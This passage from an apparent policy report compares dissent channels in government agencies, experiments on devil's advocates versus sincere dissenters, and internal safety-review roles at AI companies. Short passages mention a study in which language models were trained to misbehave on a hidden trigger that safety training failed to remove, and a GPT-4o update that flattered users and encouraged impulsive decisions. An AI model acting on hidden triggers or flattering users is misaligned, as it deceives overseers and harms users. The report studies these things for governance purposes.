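NASA usually puts a decision on hold while someone is contesting it. A manager can still go ahead, but must acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. A hold would be valuable to an engineer who opposed a launch, but it would have helped the *Columbia* engineers much less. They wanted managers to have pictures taken, and suspending the managers' refusal would not have done that. The separate chain of command would have helped them more, because they could have asked someone senior who did not answer to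 the shuttle's managers.

NASA forbids retaliation against dissenters but sets no specific penalty for it. Its engineering and technology directorate gives its highest award, which includes money, to people who dissent to protect the integrity of engineering. Employees who want anonymity can use a safety reporting system created in 1987, after the *Challenger* disaster. They mail a report to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing it on. NASA had received at least 808 reports this way by July 2020, or almost 25 a year.

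Nobody kept a comparable count of formal dissents at NASA when POGO examined the procedure in 2020, because managers settled them at the lowest level they could and the records were scattered across the agency's sites. At least two dissents had reached the head of the agency. NASA says it has many examples of dissent leading to safer decisions, but without a full list it is impossible to say how often objectors succeeded or what happened to them afterwards.

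### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence misjudged the intentions of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and a surprise attack on Yom Kippur caught Israel unprepared. In 1974, on the recommendation of an official inquiry, military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of other intelligence branches, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. Israelis often call the department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

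In September 2023 most senior Israeli officials believed that Hamas, the armed group ruling Gaza, was unlikely to start a major conflict. But the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites a television report. Two of the warnings went to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

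The unit was weak by then. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reports that it had lost officers and relevance, and that its commander held a lower rank than before. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* says it had shrunk to a handful of staff. Its members kept the right to disagree, but over the decades their superiors had given them less of the standing they needed to be taken seriously.

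Size and rank may not fully explain it. Readers who know that a unit exists to contradict everyone can easily dismiss its warnings as routine. The officer who wrote four times in three weeks was probably sincere, but readers could not be sure, and psychologists have tested in the laboratory how much such doubt matters. The published accounts also don't show how often the unit had raised false alarms before, and a warning of a "confrontation" falls well short of predicting an invasion on the scale of 7 October.

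Analysts who clearly believed their own warnings did no better. A signals intelligence sergeant known as V emailed senior officers to warn that Hamas was determined to carry out its attack plan. A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. *Bringing Politics Back In*, a 2024 analysis of the attack, argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. If that is right, a larger unit would have helped only if it could also have persuaded politicians who had little wish to hear from it.

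### Comparing the four systems

| | State Department | NRC (DPO) | NASA | Israeli unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The secretary's own staff write the reply | Reviewers usually come from outside the chain of command, but a manager decides | Technical authorities have a separate chain of command and funding | Separate department within military intelligence |
| Access to information | What the author already knows | Panel can read internal documents and interview staff | Both sides compile the facts they agree on | Checks the assessments of other branches |
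| Duty to answer | Reply normally within 30–60 working days | Written report, decision and appeal, with a target of 120 days before the 2026 revision | Decision and appeals, with no deadline | None known |
| Power to delay | None | None known; staff can object to drafts through the Non-Concurrence Process | Decision usually goes on hold, but a manager can override this | None known |
| Protection from reprisal | Ban on reprisals and on unfavourable mentions in evaluations | Ban on reprisals; anonymity through a surrogate | Ban without specific penalties; separate anonymous system for safety reports | None known |

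The duty to investigate an objection and decide on it seems to matter most. POGO judged that procedures that resolve dissent were much more likely to lead to identifiable changes than those that only report it. A diplomat who dissents can receive a reply that merely restates existing policy, whereas an NRC panel must investigate the facts. The Energy Department, which partly copied the NRC's system, goes further by requiring a decision-maker to get a senior official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendations.

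The difference may come partly from what the disputes are about. An engineer can sometimes show with a calculation that a colleague is wrong about a reactor. A diplomat who opposes a war is usually challenging a choice the president has already made, which no review panel could settle. The NRC also publishes far more about its cases than the State Department does, so its successes are easier to find.

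Letting dissenters write directly to senior leaders is clearly not enough. Both the Israeli unit and the people who wrote dissent cables could do this, and the leaders often did nothing. Bans on reprisal have not removed the fear of it either, at least at the State Department and the NRC. It is hard to show that someone was excluded from a project or given a disappointing posting because they objected, and even when investigators did show this, leaders rarely punished the people responsible. A study that the NRC commissioned in 2013 identified commitment from leaders as arguably the most important factor. This is plausible, but it makes procedures hard to design, because leaders change and a procedure most needs to restrain those who dislike criticism.

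There is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about the power to delay decisions. Only NASA clearly gives objectors this power, and without a count of its cases, nobody can compare the decisions that were delayed with those that went ahead. The value of independent funding is also uncertain, because any accidents it prevented would not appear in the record.

American government employees also have more job protection than most people in private companies. Civil-service rules generally require an agency to have a reason for dismissing a tenured employee, and the employee can appeal. Criscione kept his job even after his agency's inspector general had referred him for prosecution. A private employer could have dismissed him at will unless a specific law protected him. However, the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints told POGO that it was "untested" whether the law covers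 using a dissent channel.

Companies also have competitors, who might learn how an unreleased product works if a detailed objection to it were published. The NRC doesn't face this risk when it publishes an engineer's objection to a reactor rule. The State Department does have secrets to protect, and it has kept most dissents from the public for decades. Even so, Congress was able to use a subpoena to let its leaders see the Kabul cable. A company's employees cannot count on anyone outside the company to obtain their objections in the same way.

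## Experiments on appointed critics and sincere dissenters

Israel's devil's advocate unit may have been easy to ignore in 2023 because everyone knew its job was to disagree. Experiments by psychologists and management researchers since the 1980s mostly suggest that a group does better with an appointed critic than with none, and better still with someone who seems to believe the objection.

### Appointed critics compared with no critic

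The early experiments compared three ways for a group to plan a company's strategy. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also offers a rival plan and the group debates the two. In the consensus approach, members talk until they reach a decision everyone can accept. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three in 1986 and found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better decisions than consensus groups.

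*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used new data to explain the difference, comparing the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average for its individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member. Consensus groups did not, so agreeable discussion apparently added little to what a typical member could do alone.

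According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that in past research both techniques improved on relying on an unchallenged expert. Doing better than an unchallenged expert is a low standard, but many real decisions probably fail to meet it.

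Researchers have not settled whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies in the Executive Game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants liked it most, which contradicted earlier experiments. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. With so few groups, either result could be partly due to chance.

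### Nemeth's comparison with sincere dissent

The critics in all these studies were following instructions. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had doubted for years that such critics could substitute for people who really disagreed. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes how she tested this.

In the first experiment, which Nemeth began in 1998 with three graduate students, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people would favour a low award, and everyone chose one below $150,000.

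The experimenters had written all the messages each participant saw. Two of the other members always appeared to agree with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, but in others argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were the participant's own and how many paraphrased other people or the case material, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position.

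Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate appears to have the opposite of the intended effect. The comparison she describes supports a narrower claim, that a devil's advocate left people more one-sided than a sincere dissenter did. It does not show that they would have thought better with no critic. The experiment also could not test whether balanced thinking led to better awards, because there is no correct amount to award for pain and suffering.

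*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the solutions people produced instead of their thoughts. Groups of four discussed a management problem on screen for eight rounds. One member secretly worked for the experimenters and typed the same objections in every group, but what the others knew about this person varied. Some groups faced a sincere dissenter. The rest faced a devil's advocate whose own opinion was known to match the majority's, known to match the objections, or unknown.

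After the discussion, each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the devil's advocates. The devil's advocate's private opinion made no difference.

This result is a problem for anyone designing a critic's role. Everyone knew that one devil's advocate believed the objections, and that advocate used the same words as the dissenter, but an instruction to object was enough to remove the benefit. But the "sincere" dissenter was also typing from a script, so the experiment tested the effect of listeners believing that the critic had chosen to object. A real critic's sincerity may therefore do little good if colleagues do not believe in it.

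### Real disagreement in small groups

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied genuine disagreement in a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They found out which option each participant favoured in a decision, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

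The researchers measured what further information the groups looked for. People tend to seek material that supports what they already prefer, so a bad plan looks better the longer they study it. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Unlike Nemeth's scripted dissenter, a real one also brings different reasons and can reply, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of sincerity. It does show that real disagreement keeps its advantage when the arguments aren't typed by an experimenter's assistant.

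In a later experiment, reported by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, one of whom was the right choice. Each member had only part of the information, and they had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that initially disagreed found the right candidate more often, even when none of their members had preferred that candidate at the start. A reviewer who objects for a mistaken reason may therefore still help colleagues find the real problem.

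Appointed and sincere critics may also work well together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a member assigned to be devil's advocate. The official critic may have made it easier for a person with real doubts to speak, or the doubter may have given the critic better arguments.

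### Why an acted objection may carry less weight

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently when they know someone is playing a part. She says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. People have less reason to engage with an argument when they can't change the speaker's position. A colleague who keeps objecting, at some risk, makes the others consider that they might be wrong.

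A staged objection may also reassure people. Nemeth wrote in Spirituality & Health that people who faced a devil's advocate seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along". A group may believe it has considered the case against a plan when it has only heard it. A company could similarly mistake the existence of a contrarian for proof that it had examined a release carefully.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In the 2002 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors identified confidence as an important link between disagreement and the search for information. Real disagreement seems to make a group less sure of itself and therefore more willing to look at unwelcome evidence. But Nemeth arrived at her account of why devil's advocates fail after seeing her results, and the experiments did not record what people thought of the critic during the discussion.

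### What dissent costs the dissenter

Groups often benefit from a dissenter but reject the person anyway. In *Socially rejected while cognitively successful?*, Curşeu, Schruijer and Boroş (2012) compared how complex the shared understanding was in groups with and without a dissenter, and changed the membership of some groups partway through. Understanding was simplest in groups without dissent, more complex in groups that kept their dissenter, and most complex in groups whose dissenter had left. The researchers later suggested that the departure removed the threat while the new ideas remained. If the same happens at work, managers who push out a critic may notice no harm at first, and may even feel that the team has improved.

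Acceptance seems to help a group use dissent while the dissenter is still there. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2017) followed 537 students at a Dutch university who worked in 92 groups for a semester. At the end, each group drew a map of how 20 ideas from the course were connected. Each map's score was the number of connections multiplied by the number of kinds of connection, divided by the number of ideas used. The average score was 3.9. Students also rated how often one or two members had disagreed with the rest and whether the group had accepted what they themselves contributed.

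In groups with high acceptance, each extra point on the dissent rating was associated with a map score 1.5 points higher. In groups with low acceptance, the difference was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Groups with more dissent also tended to be less accepting. The researchers did not assign anyone to dissent, so they could not tell which of these things caused the others.

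Varol (2018) reports that groups gave devil's advocates and sincere dissenters roughly the same ratings for likeability, so appointing a critic does not seem to spare them dislike, even though everyone knows the criticism is part of the job. The role is also uncomfortable. Jeremy Jamieson, a psychologist who studied people assigned to it, told Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* that they frequently ended up apologising. They can also "overcompensate" later towards the people they had to criticise. An internal reviewer who did this could go easy on the next model.

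Nobody in these experiments had a career at stake, but at work, likeability affects who gets invited onto projects and who receives good appraisals. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who had filed formal objections reported poor ratings and exclusion from meetings. The laboratory results make those reports easier to believe and suggest that such treatment does not require a vindictive manager, because colleagues may prefer to work with someone else. A rule against dismissing contrarians would do little to prevent poor ratings or exclusion that arise this way.

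Curşeu and colleagues also discuss a 1958 theory by the psychologist E. P. Hollander, in which group members earn credit by behaving as the others expect and use it up when they dissent. In a 1982 experiment that supported the theory, dissent was most effective when the dissenter had first gone along with the majority. Someone whose only job is to object would continually use up this credit and have few chances to earn more.

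### How far the results apply to companies

The experiments on sincerity are few and old. Cohen and Berryessa (2026) still relied on the 2001 and 2002 experiments when they reviewed the question in October 2026 in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, and no large replication of Nemeth's comparison seems to have appeared. Some of the research involved managers, so it can't all be dismissed as research on students. For example, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers over several sessions. But these managers were working on exercises, so they did not stand to lose a bonus if the critic won or have to share an office with the critic for years afterward.

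Cohen and Berryessa's own study is a reason not to expect too much from a lone dissenter. They put 35 students on seven mock juries, which met by video to consider a criminal case. Each jury also included a trained assistant who voted last. If everyone else agreed, the assistant voted the other way and argued for that verdict, but could give in later. Before the discussion, 29 students privately favoured a guilty verdict and six favoured not guilty. Afterwards, nobody had moved towards the assistant. All 34 students who answered chose guilty, including the six who had favoured not guilty.

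Those six students sat on five of the seven juries, but only one jury had a student who openly dissented before the assistant voted. So on at least four juries, someone who had privately favoured acquittal either changed their mind before the first vote or kept quiet. The study is a weak test of whether dissent works because it had no juries without an assistant for comparison, discussions in which the assistant dissented lasted about nine minutes on average, and most students said they had decided on first reading the case. But it shows how easily doubts can go unheard even when people have little to lose.

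De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of conflict in working teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. Poor performance may also cause disagreement, so this does not prove that disagreement made the teams worse. Still, the finding is another reason for caution, because experiments on laboratory groups that break up after an hour cannot show the effects of months of argument.

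The experiments also measured different outcomes from those a company cares about. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Curşeu and colleagues scored maps. An AI company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model is dangerous, and a longer list of ideas helps only if someone picks the right ones. The hidden-information experiment is closest to that decision because its groups could be clearly right or wrong.

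Most of these experiments also gave the critic nothing new to discover. A tester who finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon can demonstrate it, and colleagues can check the result whatever they think of the tester's motives. A red team can therefore do much of its work without believing that the model is unsafe. Sincerity probably matters more when people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, for example about whether a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts is good enough. A contrarian who challenges the decision to release a model depends more on colleagues believing that the objection is sincere.

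### Choosing a critic

These experiments suggest that companies should give a critic's post to someone who already has doubts. They could find such people the way Schulz-Hardt, Greitemeyer and their co-authors formed their groups, by asking everyone privately for an opinion before the first meeting. The mock juries suggest that companies would miss some doubters if they waited for volunteers during the discussion. A person who doubts one product may not doubt the next, so a company might need different critics for different decisions.

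Choosing a critic who sincerely disagrees is not enough if the company then orders that person to object. Nemeth and colleagues found no benefit from a devil's advocate who believed the assigned position. The company would do better to ask the critic to examine the plan and give an honest opinion, including approval when the plan is sound. Colleagues who had seen the critic approve several releases would have reason to take an objection seriously, and the critic would earn some of the credit that Hollander described. No experiment has tested this arrangement, and a critic who is free to agree can start to agree too often.

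The dissenter's rank may matter too. *Minority Influence, Status, and the Generation of Novel Ideas* describes an experiment that gave some support to the idea that groups think of more new ideas when the dissenter has higher status. This result favours choosing a senior employee with a good record over a recent recruit, and it suggests that the declining rank of the Israeli unit's commander was a loss.

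Curşeu and colleagues suggest rotating the devil's advocate role so that no one person bears all the rejection. Rotation would also let more people experience disagreeing with the group. But the role would sometimes fall to someone with no objections, who would have to pretend to have some. A company with enough doubters could avoid this by rotating the role among them. It could also try to make dissent less unpopular. In *Minority dissent as teamwork related mental model*, Curşeu and ten Brink (2016) found that groups in the Netherlands and China viewed dissent less negatively after the experimenters had stressed the value of thinking in different directions.

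The Catholic Church, which gave the devil's advocate its name, has used both appointed and sincere critics. From 1587, an official argued against each candidate for sainthood, regardless of his own opinion. The Church eliminated the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and clearly believed it, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence.

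## Review and challenge roles inside AI companies, 2020–2026

The experiments suggest that critics are more effective when they already have doubts and their colleagues believe the objection is sincere. No leading AI company seems to choose its internal reviewers on that basis, but several have teams or committees whose job includes challenging the company's safety claims. The companies' published rules cover only some of the factors that determine how much these critics can achieve: who can remove them, what they may read, whether managers must answer them, whether they can delay a release, and whether outsiders learn that they disagreed.

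### Internal audit

In January 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. Its nine authors, mostly Google employees, included Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru. Google dismissed Gebru eleven months later. In the first of the audit's five stages, auditors compare the planned system with the company's stated principles and consider whom it might harm. They then interview the people building it, collect documents such as model cards, and test the system. Finally, they judge the results against the principles and write a plan for reducing the remaining risks. The framework borrows from older industries such as aerospace, where engineers list every way a part could fail and rate how likely and serious each failure would be.

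Internal auditors can examine training data and unreleased systems that outsiders rarely see. But they depend on their company for their jobs, and managers can ignore an unwelcome audit.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed reducing this dependence by changing who receives the findings. He used the three lines of defence model, which is common in corporate governance. In an AI company, researchers and product teams would be the first line, since they create the risks and have to manage them. A safety team that advises and challenges them would be the second. Internal auditors would be the third, and would tell the board whether the other two were working. The auditors would check whether the company's tests could have detected, for example, a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, and whether anyone acted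 on the results. They would not usually test for that ability themselves.

Schuett acknowledged that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The last problem is serious in AI, where experts disagree about which tests are any good. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considered practical choices, including how much technical information auditors need, how often they should work and whether they should be employees. Auditors hired from outside are more independent, but a company may hesitate to show them its secrets.

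Anthropic has adopted part of this idea by promising to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The reviewer does not judge whether the company's decisions were right. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. Even an accurate compliance check can leave the board knowing little about whether a model is dangerous.

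### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

The jobs on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team are probably the closest existing roles at any AI company to that of an official critic. The company tasked the team with showing how its own methods for making models safe could fail. The researcher Evan Hubinger started the team in January 2024 with two colleagues. The three had just taken part in a study in which researchers trained language models to misbehave on a hidden signal and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

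The team's job is wider than a red team's because it includes identifying any mistake Anthropic might be making on safety. Hubinger has asked readers of an online forum for suggestions. One commenter there doubted that the team would challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. That doubt is reasonable for any critic who chose to work at Anthropic, though someone who rejected the whole strategy would probably have little influence within the company.

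In October 2024 Anthropic added a requirement for internal critique to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Hubinger described the requirement as an internal review mandate in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*.

In the Stress-Testing team's best-documented review, an internal critique changed a report. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The team, which had the same information as the report's writers, checked their facts, analysed many of the results independently and wrote a critique. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from Anthropic recalled that the team disputed some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low. METR, which also reviewed the report, recorded that it had seen an unredacted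 draft of the internal critique (METR, 2025).

Anthropic (2025) says it made clarifying edits after the reviews, but that these led to no new safeguards. It published both critiques alongside the report. Anthropic wrote that it largely agreed with the reviewers and that more discussion might have settled some of their disagreements. It published without waiting for that discussion and listed possible improvements in an appendix.

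The review had a real but modest effect on the report, and the case was easy. Anthropic had already released Opus 4, and its policy did not require the report, so no launch depended on the outcome. The reviewers also agreed with the main conclusion. It is still unknown how Anthropic would treat a team that told it a finished model was too dangerous to release.

The team kept its access in 2026, when Anthropic gave it the passages redacted from the public risk report on Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A critic who can read redacted passages can tell whether they were removed to protect a real secret or to hide a weak argument. For its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a draft of the team's critique, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Sharing the draft gives the team a reader outside Anthropic, which makes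 it harder for the company's managers to bury an objection.

METR has gone further than the Stress-Testing team did in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This did not mean METR thought the risk was high. METR published two versions of its review in May, when Opus 4.6 had been in use for about three months, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

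### Who decides at Anthropic

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company handles internal criticism of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Experts inside the company draft each report, and colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can continue.

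Afterwards, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect some of its directors. If the chief executive overrules a critic, the critic's comments will therefore still reach people with more authority, but only after the decision. The policy does not require anyone to answer the comments in writing or publish them. It also does not mention the Stress-Testing team, so Anthropic could dissolve the team without breaking the policy.

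The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models already posing similar risks. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure can use that argument to justify almost any release.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. An internal reviewer could argue that a model had reached that level and that the company therefore had to pause. Anthropic now commits to a delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. Under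 the new policy, critics have to persuade the chief executive that the overall case for safety is weak.

Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now has to share them with only 200 people, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. It relies on the employees who see the full text to object if the public version leaves out something important.

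In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, without its filters against biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for revealing so much. But he noted that the Trust had not used the power it had held since April to request an outside review, and thought it should do so next time.

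The same report contains a critique written by Anthropic's model Claude. According to Zvi, the critique included one of his own worries, that a model can do well on the company's tests without being safe. An AI critic can read 186 pages quickly and has no career to protect. But Anthropic trained Claude, and one purpose of the report is to establish whether models like Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic also began to review its most capable models before its own staff used them widely. It first used one such model only in places with better controls. The early review was much shorter than a full risk assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Zvi welcomed it but pointed out that widespread internal use may be the most dangerous stage, in which case the main review should happen before it.

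### Reporting a breach or a concern

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. Every quarter, the company tells the board about all reports, including those it could not substantiate. SB 53 now requires a similar anonymous channel, but only for staff in safety roles, while Anthropic's is open to all staff.

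In an analysis of the published policy, AIWI pointed out that it covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and so was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under rules it had not published. The channel appeared to be open to outside research partners as well as employees. In 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An employee who thinks a release is unwise but within the rules still has no breach to report, and would have to raise the concern through the ordinary comments on a risk report.

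Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. This meets much of the first principle in the "Right to Warn" letter. The same promise from Daniel Kokotajlo's employer would have allowed him to sign an exit agreement and still criticise its safety record.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit papers. Employees can report suspected breaches of the law or of company policy to managers, to the legal or personnel departments, or through an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI forbids retaliation. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework let any employee report suspected breaches of the framework under the policy. As at Anthropic, the policy is more useful to someone who can point to a broken rule than to someone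 who disagrees with a decision.

### OpenAI's safety committees

OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model. Under the 2025 framework, the leaders could decide without the group's participation, so it could not delay a release by withholding its recommendation. Employees could request a summary of the test results and the group's advice, subject to limits on sensitive information. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework, so these details may change.

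OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. After negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that the committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the release was within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee can demand information from executives, but its members are directors who do not run the safety tests, so they may not know what to ask for.

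By its own account, OpenAI overruled some of its expert testers in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's numerical tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to let qualitative warnings block future releases even when the numbers looked good.

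The testers had only an impression to set against favourable figures and had not identified flattery as the fault, so it is understandable that managers preferred the figures. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty with managers who wanted harm expressed as a number. OpenAI's promise addressed that difficulty, but executives still chose speed in 2026 when two employees warned about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face.

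In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

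The two sides largely agree about who does the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether several groups under one leader still count as a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view. This would matter for a danger that spans several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to obtain dangerous biological data. Jain could still bring the groups together, so the change is less drastic than the closure of Twitter's ethics team.

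Who the safety staff report to may matter more. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. It is unclear how that executive's post relates to Jain's. An executive with both jobs can build safety work into research early, but also has to judge objections that would delay their own projects.

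### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, in addition to the Responsibility and Safety Council. Under the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, a company governance body must find the written case for the model's safety adequate before general release. On paper, Google DeepMind's reviewers can therefore refuse a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. The company does not publish its reviewers' objections or votes, so outsiders cannot tell how often they refuse.

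Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), reviewers from several disciplines examine the remaining risk as needed. A leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. The framework includes no independent critic role. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger such as malicious use. It also says employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Zvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. An employee with that responsibility but no assigned time or authority would find it hard to oppose a launch.

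| | Who appoints or removes the critics | What they may see | Duty to answer them in writing | Power to delay a release | Published disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Managers; no published protection for the posts | Stress-Testing team sees text redacted from public reports | None for comments on risk reports | None; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Published the team's 2025 critique; no duty to publish others |
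| OpenAI | Company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | None known | None for the advisory group; the board's committee can halt a release | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Company leaders | Written safety cases | None known | A governance body must approve the safety case | None known |
| Meta | No separate critic named | Risk assessments | None known | The leadership team can withhold approval | None known |
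| xAI | Company assigns risk owners | Not stated | None known | Not stated | None known |

No company seems to give the same person both close knowledge of the tests and the power to delay a release. Anthropic's Stress-Testing team can read almost everything but must persuade the chief executive. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release but depends on other people to tell it about problems. Letting testers take objections straight to such a committee, and get a written answer before the launch, would close much of that gap. Critics may have more influence than these rules suggest, because executives sometimes listen to a trusted colleague when they don't have to. But a critic can lose that influence when the executive leaves or the company reorganises.

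### Outside evaluators after September 2026

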